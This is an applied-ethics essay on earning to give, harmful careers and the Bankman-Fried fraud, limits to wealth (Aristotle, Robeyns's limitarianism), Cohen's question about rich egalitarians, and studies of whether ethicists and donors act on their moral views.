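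Pummer's permission might protect her better, since research and trading are so different and she may care deeply about research. But it would have to be very strong to outweigh 510 lives. Most people would still say she may work in the laboratory, and it seems reasonable to trust that judgment more than any particular formula.

Things are different if Ana doesn't mind which job she does. In *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer argues that it is often wrong to give less help instead of more, even when the sacrifice involved would make it permissible to give none. If Ana would enjoy both jobs equally, live on $80,000 in both and take either one only to help people, she seems to have no excuse for choosing the less helpful one.

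### George and the weapons laboratory

Replaceability leads to a more uncomfortable conclusion in an example from Williams's *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridged version of his half of the book with Smart. George is a newly qualified chemist in poor health. His wife has to go out to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job researching chemical weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a keener chemist who will push the research harder. If he accepts, he will have money for his family and the research will go more slowly, so utilitarians think he obviously ought to accept.

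One objection to George taking the job is that it would make him too unhappy. But Williams pointed out that utilitarians can't consistently give this unhappiness much weight, because it would come from George's belief that he was doing wrong, which by their standards is mistaken. The objection also leaves out George's own reason for refusing, which is that he opposes chemical weapons. Doubling his pay might make up for his unhappiness, but he would still oppose them. And even great unhappiness would show only that he may refuse the job, not that accepting it would be wrong.

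A different objection is that George would be party to a wrong. A getaway driver can't clear himself by saying that the gang had another driver. However, if George really would slow the research down, the people whom the weapons might kill are safer if he takes the job. MacAskill compares another of Williams's cases, in which a captain will have twenty captives shot unless Jim, a visitor, shoots one of them himself. The captives beg Jim to do it, and even Williams thought that he probably should. So the objection is strong if George would do the job well, and weaker if he would do it slowly on purpose. (He would then be deceiving his employer, which few people would hold against him.)

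Williams was most concerned with George's convictions. He thought that each person is more responsible for what he does than for what others do. George's disgust expresses his judgment that making these weapons is wrong, and if he treated it as just an unpleasant feeling to weigh against his salary, he would lose part of his moral identity.

MacAskill is willing to grant this about George but thinks it applies to few graduates. Many have no deep objection to the careers open to them, and some of those who do object are mistaken. A climate campaigner who hates oil companies only because she wants less carbon dioxide in the air could work for one and fund campaigns with her pay. MacAskill's historical example is Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx.

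Engels is a good example of someone committed to a result, but some people are committed to not doing a certain thing themselves. A pacifist who refuses to fight would break his principles by joining the army, even if he shot badly on purpose. Likewise, if George is committed to not making chemical weapons, he would break that commitment by making them, even if he worked slowly. Ana doesn't face this problem unless she objects to trading.

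### Can donations make up for a harmful job?

MacAskill also defends the bolder claim that it is often better to donate from a well-paid but morally controversial career than from a harmless one that pays less. If Sophie became an oil engineer, she would probably cause no more pollution than whoever else would have taken the job, so nobody would be worse off and the people she gave to would be better off. If she speculated in wheat, she might hurt different poor people from those her replacement would have hurt. MacAskill thinks this could still be justified if she didn't intend the harm and her donations did far more good. He cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them badly, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

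If replaceability excused harmful work, it could excuse everyone who does it. Suppose a hundred salesmen sell worthless funds to pensioners, and each can truthfully say that someone else would have made his sales. Then no individual salesman has made a difference, yet the pensioners have lost their savings. Donations may not make up for the harm either. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog quotes a Wall Street veteran as saying that everyone in the business of turning mortgages into investments would have to give more to charity than they had ever made to undo the harm they caused.

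80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which MacAskill co-wrote, is more cautious than his article. It advises against any career that directly causes significant harm, even if the total good seems greater. Its reasons are that people tend to overestimate the good they will do and overlook what the job does to their character and reputation, and that there is usually a harmless job that pays nearly as well. It allows exceptions when the benefits are roughly 100 times the harm, though it says some people would accept ten times and others would want over 1,000. When the harm is only a side effect, benefits of two to five times the harm may be enough.

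By these standards, Ana's trading passes fairly easily. On the same rough estimates, if she gave $100,000 for mosquito nets, she would do about 96 times as much good as harm. Most of those who lost money to her would also be wealthy investors who knew the risks, like friends playing poker.

However, a favourable ratio doesn't mean that a donation has repaired the harm. If Ana emits a tonne of carbon dioxide and pays to remove two, the people she would have harmed are better off than if she had done neither. If she instead sells a pensioner a worthless fund and buys malaria medicine with the commission, she helps a child, but the pensioner has still lost money.

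### The Bankman-Fried fraud

Sam Bankman-Fried was once the best-known example of earning to give. He founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, with the stated aim of giving his fortune away. Christopher Michaelson and Jennifer Tosti-Kharas report in *Wealth or work?* (King's Business School) that his wealth peaked at around $26 billion in early 2022 and fell to almost nothing later that year, when FTX went bankrupt. Billions of dollars of customers' money had gone missing. A jury convicted him on all seven counts in November 2023, and he is serving 25 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026 (Washington Examiner, *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried*, 2026) and let an $11 billion forfeiture order stand (American Bankruptcy Institute, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, 2026).

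Sam Bankman-Fried's case shows that a promise to give money away does not guarantee honesty, and that people who share a donor's aims may misjudge his character. 80,000 Hours had featured him on its page about earning to give, and later said it was ashamed of having promoted him. Charities also suffered, because FTX tried to take back donations in its bankruptcy filings.

Bankman-Fried's case doesn't show that earning to give makes people dishonest. He is one man, and plenty of founders have committed fraud without planning to give anything away. MacAskill's article had already ruled out careers like drug dealing, and his argument gives no support to stealing from customers. We also can't learn much from the case about someone like Ana, who would give away part of an honest salary each year. Still, the argument does encourage people to compare total benefits with total harms, and someone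 used to thinking that way might more easily believe that billions for charity justify a lie. It is hard to know whether Bankman-Fried reasoned like this.

### What advisers say now

80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* (2014, last revised March 2023) says that earning to give isn't typically the best way to make an impact, and recommends it only in jobs that are harmless or beneficial. The approach suits people who are much better at a well-paid job than at anything more directly useful, or who already have such a job and want to stay. The charity is unsure about recommending that people try to become extremely rich, because they may be tempted to act unethically to protect a fortune. It advises anyone who does pursue such wealth to choose advisers willing to challenge them and to set up formal checks on their own decisions.

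One example is Jeff Kaufman, who was a software engineer at Google. He and his wife, Julia Wise, gave away about $2 million over 13 years. In 2022 he left to help build a system that looks for signs of new pandemics in wastewater, and the couple now expect to do most of their good through their work.

Other advisers also put little emphasis on earning to give. Giving What We Can, which runs the 10% pledge, says in *GWWC's 2026 strategy* that it won't organise groups around earning to give that year. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, says in EconTalk's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026) that chasing a big salary does little for a person's own happiness.

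Share sales by Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies could make a great deal of money available for charities that effective altruists favour, according to *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026). Effective altruists try to find the ways of helping that do the most good per dollar. Some of the companies' employees and early investors are committed to earning to give. If they fund the cheapest ways of saving lives before Ana does, her donations will save fewer people. If the cost of saving a life doubled to $10,000, she would save only ten people a year by trading. She would then do more good in the laboratory, unless her replacement there were at least two-thirds as good as she is.

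## Can a person have too much money?

If Ana trades and gives nothing away, she will end up rich. If she lives on $80,000 a year and saves the rest, she will have a million dollars after ten years, even without interest. Some philosophers think nobody should have more than a certain amount of wealth, even if they earned every dollar honestly.

### Aristotle on getting what a household needs

In a passage of the *Politics* reprinted in Trebuchet's *Scenes of Plenty*, Aristotle distinguishes two kinds of moneymaking. The necessary kind is part of running a household and provides things like food. It has a limit, because a household can use only so much. The unnecessary kind has no limit, and people who practise it turn every skill into a way of getting rich, even medicine, whose aim is health.

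In *Limits to Wealth in the History of Western Philosophy*, Kramm and Robeyns (2023) explain why Aristotle thought people make the mistake of wanting unlimited wealth. Some people care about living but not about living well. Their desire for life has no limit, so they want an unlimited amount of whatever sustains it. But wealth is only useful for getting something else, so a person needs only a limited amount, just as a cook with six guests needs only a certain amount of flour.

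Adam Smith noticed a different reason why people never feel they have enough. They want only as much food as they can eat, but their desire for fine houses and clothes, which they enjoy largely because others admire them, has no limit. John Maynard Keynes similarly thought the desire to feel superior to others might be insatiable. If two neighbours each want the bigger boat, no amount of money will satisfy them both.

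Aristotle's argument against wanting money for its own sake is persuasive, but it sets no particular limit on wealth. Ana could stop once she had paid for her house by the sea, while someone who wanted to build a space station would need billions. Aristotle could answer that nobody needs a space station to live well. According to DesRoches (2014), scholars have read him as setting a "natural limit" to moneymaking, above which people can't be fully happy. But locating such a limit requires an account of what a good life includes. Kramm and Robeyns point out that Plato and Aristotle mostly objected to the pursuit of wealth, not to having it, so an heir who hardly thinks about money could escape their criticism.

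### The riches line

In *Having Too Much* (2017), the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns defends "limitarianism", the view that it is wrong to have more resources than one needs to flourish fully. She calls the point at which a person has enough the "riches line", and anything above it "surplus money".

She uses "flourishing" to mean the material side of a good life, such as health, housing, education, leisure and being able to get around. The requirements vary with time and place, and she wants citizens to settle them by public debate. She expects that Europeans today would include a decent car or good public transport, but not a private jet.

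To find out whether someone is above the line, Robeyns starts with their income after tax and subtracts reasonable costs of earning it, such as childcare. She adds the yearly income they would get if they exchanged their assets for an income for life. She then adjusts the total for disability and household size, so a parent supporting a family of six might be below the line on a salary that would put a colleague who lives alone above it.

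Suppose the line is $200,000 a year, similar to a figure Robeyns uses as an illustration, and Ana has an income of $180,000. After saving $100,000 a year for ten years, she has a million dollars, which would give her another $25,000 a year for forty years, ignoring interest. Her total is then $205,000, of which $5,000 is surplus. If she had given the $100,000 to poor families each year instead, her total would be only $80,000, because Robeyns subtracts gifts that raise someone else's standard of living. Robeyns doesn't subtract gifts to political campaigns or the arts, since they let the donor decide which causes get more money.

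### Why surplus money might be wrong

In that article, Robeyns gives two arguments that depend on the effects that being rich has in the world as it is. She takes no position on whether being rich is bad in itself.

The first is that surplus money undermines political equality. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Christiano, she describes four ways in which rich people turn money into power:

- They fund politicians, who then feel indebted to them.
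- They help decide who can afford to run for office at all.
- They buy newspapers and pay for lobbyists and think tanks.
- If they own large firms, they can threaten to move production abroad when voters want stricter pollution rules.

One reply is to regulate campaign spending instead of limiting wealth. Dean Machin has suggested letting the super-rich choose between giving up their excess wealth and giving up some of their political rights. Robeyns thinks such measures would help but not enough, because a billionaire who can't vote can still pay for a think tank or have dinner with a minister. This seems right about billionaires but is much less convincing about Ana, whose $5,000 surplus would not buy much influence.

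The second argument is that surplus money could meet other people's urgent needs. Since this money doesn't help its owner to flourish, Robeyns says it has "zero moral weight" for the owner, who therefore has no good reason to keep it. She asks for less than Singer does, because her principle doesn't apply to money that people spend on piano lessons or a holiday abroad. But she includes more needs than he does, such as those of homeless people in Chicago and psychiatric patients who harm themselves. Her argument applies whether a fortune came from an invention, a crime or an inheritance.

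"Zero" is probably an exaggeration, since very rich people seemed more satisfied than comfortably off people in the surveys described earlier. Robeyns sets such evidence aside because she doesn't measure flourishing by how satisfied people feel, but it is hard to believe that a man gains nothing from a yacht he loves. Her argument doesn't depend on his gaining nothing, though. Under the logarithmic model and Scheffler's rule, someone spending $1 million a year could justify keeping his last dollar only if he gave his own interests a thousand times as much weight as those of a person living on $1,000.

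### A legal limit and a personal one

In her book *Limitarianism* (2024), Robeyns proposes two limits on wealth. The political limit, about 10 million euros, dollars or pounds per person, is the most a society should let anyone have. The ethical limit, about one million, is the most people should let themselves keep. According to The Week's *Limitarianism*, she intends these figures for countries with adequate social safety nets, like the Netherlands. This condition is sensible because someone without public health care or a state pension may need to save much more.

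Damborenea and Brouwer (2024), in *Review of Ingrid Robeyns’ Limitarianism*, note that Robeyns’ earlier article had only one line. They consider the political figure a guess, but she bases the ethical figure on research.

If Ana's savings grew by 5% a year, she would reach the ethical limit after about eight years and the political limit after about 37. Until then, she could buy a $700,000 house by the sea without exceeding either limit. She could also spend the extra $100,000 on holidays every year for the rest of her life, because a limit on wealth doesn't restrict people who spend all they earn.

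### Where the Dutch draw the line

Robeyns, van der Lippe and colleagues (2018), in *Are there limits to wealth according to the Dutch?*, tested whether ordinary people recognise a riches line. They sent a survey to 3,350 members of a panel chosen to represent the Dutch population, and 2,561 completed it. Respondents read descriptions of ten families, each better off than the last, and rated them on a five-point scale from "just enough" to "extremely rich". These are five of the families:

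| Savings | Home, cars and holidays | Respondents who called the family extremely rich |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €100,000 | Villa, Volkswagen and Audi | 15% |
| €200,000 | Villa, second home in southern France, Mercedes and Audi | 48% |
| €500,000 | The same, with a swimming pool and five holidays a year | 67% |
| €1 million | The same, with a Porsche instead of the Audi | 83% |
| €10 million | The same | 94% |

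Nearly everyone thought at least one of the ten families was extremely rich (fewer than 4% thought none was), but they disagreed about how rich a family had to be to count. The survey may make them look more critical of luxury than they are, because it described "extremely rich" partly as having more luxury than anyone needs. Someone who thought a family was extremely rich but didn't find its luxury excessive had no suitable answer.

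Only 5% of respondents favoured a cap on wealth, while 80% opposed one, and 82% saw no problem with people becoming extremely rich if they earned the money fairly and paid their taxes. But half thought it undesirable for Jeff Bezos to have $98 billion, twice as many as disagreed, and 83% thought it a problem if extremely rich people had more influence over politicians than others did. Most respondents therefore seem to share Robeyns's worry about the political influence of the rich but oppose the limit on wealth she proposes.

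### Is any line arbitrary?

Lawmakers often need a precise number where the underlying difference is gradual, even though the exact cutoff can seem odd. With a riches line at $10 million, for example, someone with $9,999,999 would have done nothing wrong. People don't become fit to vote overnight when they turn eighteen, and economists use poverty lines without thinking that one more dollar ends a family's troubles. Robeyns and colleagues say that people could settle a riches line politically in the same way.

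A more serious objection is that the arguments for a limit on wealth don't support setting it at the point where people flourish fully. *Limitarianism and Relative Thresholds* (Harel Ben Shahar, 2025) argues that there is no reason to expect political inequality to begin exactly there. Many people who flourish can't afford to fund a think tank, and in a poorer society, someone might dominate politics without having enough to flourish. Taxing away all money above the limit might also raise more than urgent needs require, or much less.

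Robeyns has conceded that the riches line and the limit above which the state takes money need not be the same. Harel Ben Shahar goes further and proposes several limits, each suited to a different justification, and for both of Robeyns's original arguments prefers a limit relative to what others have. An Israeli law of 2016 similarly barred banks and other financial companies from paying senior managers more than 35 times the company's lowest salary.

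This would fit the political argument better, since influence depends on having more than other people. But *The Expressive Injustice of Being Rich* warns that having many limits makes it harder to see what limitarians have in common. It also makes the view harder to explain to voters, who might remember "nobody should have more than ten million" but not a list of ratios.

### Would a cap leave less money for the poor?

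Suppose a business owner could earn another $1 million above the line. If the state took 70% of it, she might do the work and pay $700,000 in tax, but if the state took all of it, she might not do the work and so pay nothing. In 2017, Robeyns reported a consensus among economists that a top tax rate of about 70% raises the most money. If Kleven's rough estimate is right, other people's incomes would also fall if top earners stopped working.

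Robeyns accepts that this is a serious challenge to her argument from urgent needs. If those needs were all that mattered, the state should set whatever tax rate raises the most money. The argument from political equality could still justify taking everything above the line, even if that left less to spend on the poor. Her two arguments can therefore support different tax rates, and she would choose between them according to whether meeting urgent needs or political equality matters more.

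She adds that people also work for the challenge or for honour, and that anyone who still has surplus money after tax should give it away. This has a similar weakness to Cohen's appeal to talented workers, because an owner who stops working when the state takes everything may also stop when expected to give everything away. Perhaps for this reason, Robeyns concedes in her book that bad effects on incentives might weaken the case for a strict legal limit, but not the case for an ethical limit. The review *Limitarianism and its limits* (2025) finds her case against extreme wealth persuasive but her answer about incentives not fully satisfactory.

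Robeyns (2025), in *Limitarianism and Capitalism*, calls the political limit a "regulative ideal", a goal worth pursuing even if no society reaches it. She denies that it amounts to communism, because it doesn't require abolishing markets or private property. This makes the proposal easier to defend but also less distinctive, since many people who wouldn't support a cap want higher taxes on the rich.

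### Enough for everyone, or equality

Some critics think that limitarians have mistaken a symptom for the problem. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt accused the very rich of "economic gluttony", but he thought that distributive justice requires only that everyone have enough. If he is right, a billionaire's fortune is unjust only when others have too little. Robert Huseby, another critic, argues that large inequalities threaten political equality whatever the absolute amounts, which is a reason to care about equality rather than a particular sum.

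Robeyns largely accepts the point about foundations. If everyone's needs were met and politics were fair, neither of her 2017 arguments would count against riches. But she thinks most principles of distributive justice are about who should receive resources, whereas hers is equally about who should give them up. People who disagree about whether justice requires equality or sufficiency could also agree on an upper limit. These points are a good defence of limitarianism as a practical rule, which can be needed even if it isn't a basic principle of ethics.

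### Earning a fortune and keeping it

Robeyns now also argues that nobody morally deserves to be super-rich. Someone who did deserve a fortune would have a stronger complaint about losing it. Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* objects that the fact that nobody gets rich alone doesn't justify a cap on wealth, just as basketball players' dependence on their teammates doesn't justify limiting how many points each may score. The objection is sound, because showing that Ana doesn't fully deserve her money removes one reason for letting her keep it but doesn't show that she must give it up.

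In Current Affairs' *It's Basically Just Immoral To Be Rich*, Nathan Robinson sets aside whether the rich deserve their money and asks whether they may keep it. He discusses Robert Nozick's example of Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star whose fans each happily pay 25 cents to watch him play. If four million fans pay, he has a million dollars and seems to have wronged no one. Robinson is willing to grant this. One could even think that companies may pay their bosses anything they like and that taxation is theft. But none of this settles whether Chamberlain may keep the million while other people can't afford medical care. Similarly, someone who has an EpiPen and meets a child with a severe allergic reaction can't excuse himself from helping by proving that he paid for it.

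Robinson goes too far when he says that keeping wealth is a decision to deprive others, since the man with the EpiPen didn't cause the allergy. But he can condemn a refusal to help without that claim. It is harder to say when a rich person may stop helping.

Robinson proposes a "maximum moral income" of about $100,000 per person, plus $50,000 for each child, and argues that people must give away everything above it. Two parents with one child could keep $250,000. If the limit applies to pay after tax, Ana could keep $100,000 and would have to give away $80,000 a year. Robinson suspects the right figure is much lower, but chose one he hoped everyone could accept.

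### Is great wealth bad for the rich?

Crummett (2017), in *Wealth, Well-Being, and the Danger of Having Too Much*, argues that the very richest people would lose little in a more equal society and might even gain. He means people who make tens of millions of dollars a year, or own many tens of millions, and mostly keep it or spend it on themselves. His claim is more modest than the guarantee Sidgwick looked for, that duty and self-interest never conflict.

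Crummett thinks they get little from the last part of their fortunes. Even someone who mainly wants security doesn't need that much, since $19 million would pay out $75,000 a year for 253 years. Against these small benefits he sets five possible harms:

- They take part in an inequality that damages their own society.
- Wealth may spoil their character. In one experiment, people who had been led to feel rich took more sweets from a supply meant for children.
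- It can cut them off from other people. Cohen remarked that a rich man who has to take the bus for a day can't complain about it to someone who takes it every day.
- Many religions regard wealth as a spiritual danger.
- They may pass these problems on to their children. In a study mainly of families with at least $100 million, almost half of the heirs were highly concerned that their inheritance would hurt their relationships.

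In a more equal society, the rich would avoid some of these harms, share in better public goods and keep some of the pleasures of being rich. A man who enjoys having the largest yacht in the harbour could still have the largest after a tax that made everyone's yacht smaller. Crummett thinks the rich would soon get used to higher taxes, and notes that the top rate in the United States was 91% in 1963.

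His evidence is fairly weak, as he partly admits. He knew of no direct research on the happiness of the vastly wealthy, and he relied on the finding that happiness plateaus at an income of $75,000, which Killingsworth's later work contradicts for most people. Experiments that briefly make students feel rich may also reveal little about people who have been rich for decades.

A selfish billionaire who cares only about pleasure may not mind the first two harms, damaging his society and having a bad character. Crummett can reply that these things are bad for him whether he minds or not, but that assumes being good is part of a person's welfare, which many egoists would deny. Crummett's argument is strongest for people who already care about their children and neighbours and haven't noticed what their money is doing to them.

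Crummett's argument does little to resolve Ana's conflict. He takes no position on people who are merely very wealthy, and even after 37 years of careful saving she would have only about $10 million. His argument doesn't rule out that the extra $100,000 a year would be quite good for her.

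## What do people with altruistic values owe, and do they act on them?

Suppose Ana's strongest values concern other people. She thinks it is unjust that traders live so much better than cleaners, and she votes for parties that promise to tax people like her more heavily. But she keeps all of her $180,000. Unlike a selfish colleague who keeps the same amount, she doesn't seem to live by her values.

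G. A. Cohen raised this problem in a lecture, *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*, and in an article, *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're so Rich* (2000). He thought it applied to him too, since he earned a fairly high salary and gave away only a small fraction of it. One of his examples is Harold Lever, a millionaire British Labour politician. In the 1970s, when the party was in danger of insolvency, a caller to a radio show asked Lever why he didn't pay off its debts himself, since he would still have plenty left. Lever didn't answer, and the host didn't think he should have to.

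### Believing in equality and staying rich

Cohen didn't doubt that rich egalitarians are sincere. He asked whether someone can consistently fit this description:

- She believes in equality.
- She is rich, and keeps most of her money.
- She thinks her behaviour is in line with her principles.

Ana could give up the last claim and admit that she ought to give the money away but doesn't. People usually call this weakness of will, though Cohen thought the name was often too kind, because people can give in to temptation calmly. Socrates held that nobody intentionally does what they think is wrong. In the early 1960s, the Oxford philosopher Alan Montefiore asked many people whether this was possible. About half said yes and half said no, and both groups thought the answer was obvious. Cohen thought people could easily do what they believe is wrong. If Ana sincerely regrets keeping the money,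 that is evidence that she believes she shouldn't keep it. Her beliefs are then consistent, and only her behaviour is at fault.

Ana could also value equality without thinking she has a duty to promote it. Cohen compares this to someone who thinks London would look better with more neo-Gothic buildings but doesn't feel obliged to join a society that campaigns for them. This is a good answer for someone who merely thinks a more equal world would be nicer. It is harder to accept from Ana because she thinks inequality is unjust, yet she keeps what she gains from it when she could pass it on to people who lose by it. She is like someone who believes a will was forged but still lives in the house she inherited under it.

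Ana is inconsistent only if she says that inequality is unjust, keeps what she gains from it, and thinks her behaviour needs no justification. Cohen therefore looked at the justifications that rich egalitarians might give.

### Excuses for keeping the money

Ana might say that her $100,000 would be too little to matter. Cohen replied that she could still make a huge difference to many people. Getting twenty people out of dire poverty is important, even if it's a tiny achievement when five million are in it. Nearly every rich egalitarian gives something, and someone who thinks a large gift is too small to matter can hardly defend giving a smaller one. The excuse works better for people who care about the gap between rich and poor as such, since one donor can't do much to narrow it. Cohen guessed that most egalitarians care more about how badly off the poorest people are.

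A second excuse is that equality is the state's job. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a state claims the right to govern all its citizens, so it owes them equal concern and must distribute resources equally. On this view, Ana has no such duty because she claims no such right. If the state fails, she should try to change its policy, perhaps by giving time or money to a political party, but she needn't reduce her income to what it would be in an equal society. Cohen doubted that equality matters only because states claim authority. In Dworkin's own best-known example, immigrants on an island agree to divide its resources equally before they have decided whether to create a state.

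In *If You're an Egalitarian, You Shouldn't Be So Rich* (2020), Jason Brennan and Chris Freiman argue that the usual excuses for not donating prove too much, because they would also excuse people from supporting egalitarian institutions. If Ana may keep her money because one gift achieves so little, she may also stay at home on election day, since one vote usually achieves even less. This is a strong reply to the excuse that one gift achieves little, but a weaker reply to Dworkin, who didn't rely on that excuse. But Dworkin accepted a duty of compassion towards starving people, at home or abroad, so even if he was right about equality, Ana couldn't use his argument to refuse to pay for malaria medicine.

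Thomas Nagel suggested that it is reasonable to tax people to help the poor but unreasonable to expect them to give the same amount voluntarily, partly because it is so hard to make oneself give. Cohen answered that a donor can sign a banker's order and then stop thinking about it. He imagined a soldier who must lose a foot to save a comrade. Sawing it off himself would be far worse than having somebody else do it. But if an electric blade will cut it off five minutes after someone presses a button, it hardly matters who presses it. Signing the banker's order is like pressing the button, because nearly all the loss comes afterwards and would be the same under a tax.

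Cohen took two other excuses more seriously. One is that a lone donor falls behind her peers, and so do her children. If all rich parents paid a higher tax, no child would miss out on a bicycle that every friend had, but if only Molly's father gives his money away, he has to explain to her why Johnny's father can buy one. Parents in an unequal society also have more reason to save, because their children may be unlucky and get little help. This could justify Ana saving something for a child, but not buying a house by the sea.

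The other excuse is that it is hard to give up a life one is used to. Cohen found it in David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which Fulvia Morgana, an Italian Marxist with a maid and a Maserati, explains that being poor with dignity takes generations to learn. Cohen thought she had a point, because someone used to wealth may feel constantly deprived on an income that would satisfy other people. The excuse fails if equality means that people should have equal resources, but it has some force if their welfare matters too.

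It doesn't help Ana much, however, because she isn't yet used to $180,000. If she signs the banker's order before her first bonus arrives, she won't have to give up anything she is used to. A trader who has had twenty years to get used to the money has a better excuse, though he could have foreseen the problem.

Cohen did not decide whether rich egalitarians can justify themselves. Macleod (2012), in *If You’re a Libertarian, How Come You’re So Rich?*, thinks rich socialists have a satisfactory answer if we take a more nuanced view of how closely people must follow their political principles. That may be true of a professor with a comfortable salary and three children. But Ana would have to explain why her principles don't require her to give away even the money she can comfortably do without.

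### Saving two children, one or none

An altruist who decides to give must also choose where. In a commonly cited example, $40,000 could train a guide dog for one blind person in the United States or pay for surgery that reverses the effects of trachoma, an eye disease, for 2,000 people in Africa. Suppose Ana has a personal prerogative to keep her last $40,000. It seems odd to say she may keep it but may not spend it on the guide dog, which would at least help somebody. In *Whether and Where to Give*, Pummer estimates that about half of the 300 or more people he asked thought that anyone who may keep a sum of money may give it to any charity they like.

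The philosopher Joe Horton (not the Horton who wrote about fair shares) showed why this is a difficult problem. Suppose two children are about to die, and you can save one or both of them only by sacrificing your arms. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, discusses Horton's argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. You may save neither child, because losing your arms is such a great sacrifice.
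2. It would be wrong to save only one, because you could save both by making the same sacrifice.
3. If one option is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to choose the permissible one over the wrong one.
4. So you ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

The conclusion is hard to accept. If you dislike one of the children and are willing to save only the other, surely morality shouldn't discourage you from doing that.

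Horton solves the problem by rejecting premise 1 for people who are willing to lose their arms. If you are unwilling to make that sacrifice, you may save neither child, but if you would make it to save one, you ought to save both. If you still aren't going to save both, you ought to save one rather than none. This last duty is a conditional obligation, because it depends on what else you are going to do.

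Pummer sees two difficulties with Horton's view. Anyone who makes a sacrifice was willing to make it, so the view implies that the sacrifice was already required, and that no sacrifice anyone actually makes for others is supererogatory. The view also seems to require less of selfish people. Suppose two people each keep their arms and let the children die. On Horton's view, the one who was willing to help but loved her arms too much acted wrongly, while the one who never considered helping did not.

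Pummer rejects premise 3 instead. In his example, you can press a button that saves a hundred children, or another that saves the same hundred and a separate child's foot. Either button will drop you into a pit of red-hot coals. You may press neither, but it would be wrong to press the first, because you would be letting a child lose a foot for no reason. Premise 3 then implies that if you aren't going to save the foot, you ought to let the hundred children die. That is absurd, so the premise must be false. Pummer thinks you ought to save both children or neither, but if you aren't going to save both, you may save one or none.

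The two solutions have different implications for Ana:

| If Ana is willing to give away the $40,000 | Horton | Pummer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May she keep it? | No | Yes |
| May she train the guide dog instead of paying for the surgery? | No | No |
| If she isn't going to pay for the surgery, what then? | She ought to train the dog | She may train the dog or keep the money |

Pummer's view seems better, because it is hard to believe that Ana loses her permission to keep the money just by becoming willing to give it. Some people worry that donors who hear this view will stop giving, since that is the easiest way to avoid doing wrong. Pummer replies that bad effects wouldn't make the view false, and that if even a few donors switched to much better charities, they could more than make up for those who stopped.

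The argument applies most clearly when the better gift involves no greater sacrifice. In *Effective altruism for everyone* (2017), Horton and Pummer defend the principle that it is wrong to make a sacrifice for some good when you could make the same sacrifice for a greater one. But if Ana loves the clinic where her sister works, giving to strangers instead would be a further sacrifice, which she may be entitled to refuse. A slight preference for the clinic wouldn't be enough to justify the lesser gift. If you could save one person by losing an arm, or a hundred by losing an arm and getting a sore throat, it would still seem wrong to save the one.

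Other philosophers doubt that donors have this duty at all. McMahan (2018) thinks you must prevent the greater harm if you have already borne the cost, as when you have run into a burning building and can now carry out either a child or a parrot. But donors normally haven't parted with their money when they choose a charity, so he thinks they may generally choose the lesser good. Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, calls Horton and Pummer's approach "half-hearted non-consequentialism" because it assumes that people must do the most good unless a sacrifice excuses them. Someone who rejects that assumption might say that Ana may choose whichever charity she likes simply because the money is hers. Pummer answers that ownership doesn't seem to justify using $1,000 to save one stranger when the money could save a hundred, which seems right.

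### What people do with their money

If thinking about ethics made people more generous, professors of ethics should give more than their colleagues. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments at universities in five American states. They asked the professors how morally good or bad various acts were, and then how they themselves behaved. The ethicists took a somewhat stricter view of charitable giving than the others, but they didn't report significantly better behaviour on this or any of the other seven issues, which included voting and keeping in touch with one's mother. The link between what ethicists thought and what they did was weakest for charity.

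Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 German-speaking professors. According to Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019), these were ethicists, other philosophers and professors of other subjects. Schönegger and Wagner also found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues, though ethicists reported eating less meat.

Both studies relied mostly on what professors said about themselves, and 42% of those Schwitzgebel and Rust approached didn't return the survey. The studies also can't show that studying ethics has no effect, because people who become ethicists might have been less generous otherwise. They don't show that ethicists are hypocrites either, because the survey asked how *good* it is to give, not whether people have to. Someone who rates giving as very good but gives little may think of it as Cohen's imaginary Londoner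 thinks of neo-Gothic architecture.

Some evidence suggests that a philosophical argument can lead people to give more. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) told American adults that they might win $100 and asked how much of it they would give to a highly rated poverty charity if they won. Among the 975 people whose answers were analysed, those who had first read a version of Singer's pond argument promised $41.83 on average, compared with $35.66 for those who had read nothing. People who had seen a picture and story of one needy child promised $45.51, which wasn't significantly different from the result for the argument.

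The argument raised gifts by about $6, or 17%. This is weak evidence, since the researchers tested only for an increase, and a standard two-sided version of their main test would fall just short of significance. The experiment also can't show whether the effect lasts, or whether the argument would increase giving from a salary, since people were promising part of a prize they probably wouldn't win.

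People seem to share much less money when they have earned it. In a "dictator game", one person gets some money and decides how much to share with a stranger, who has no say. In 2002 the economists Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren had some students earn $10 or $40 by answering exam questions before they played. When the experimenters handed out the money, fewer than 20% of dictators kept it all. When the dictators had earned it, at least 70% did. When they had earned it and not even the experimenters could tell who gave what, about 95% kept everything.

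The game didn't test whether students would give to someone in need, such as a child with malaria, so it is only limited evidence against the hope that traders will give away their bonuses. The strangers were other people in the experiment, and a student may reasonably see no reason to hand over her exam winnings to someone who is no worse off than she is.

People were far more generous in the experiment that gave $10,000 to each of 200 people. Ryan Dwyer and colleagues reported in 2023 that the recipients spent an average of over $6,400 on things that benefited others, including almost $1,700 on donations to charity. The researchers had asked half of them to post about their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private. Both groups were about equally generous, so the recipients probably weren't just trying to look good to their followers.

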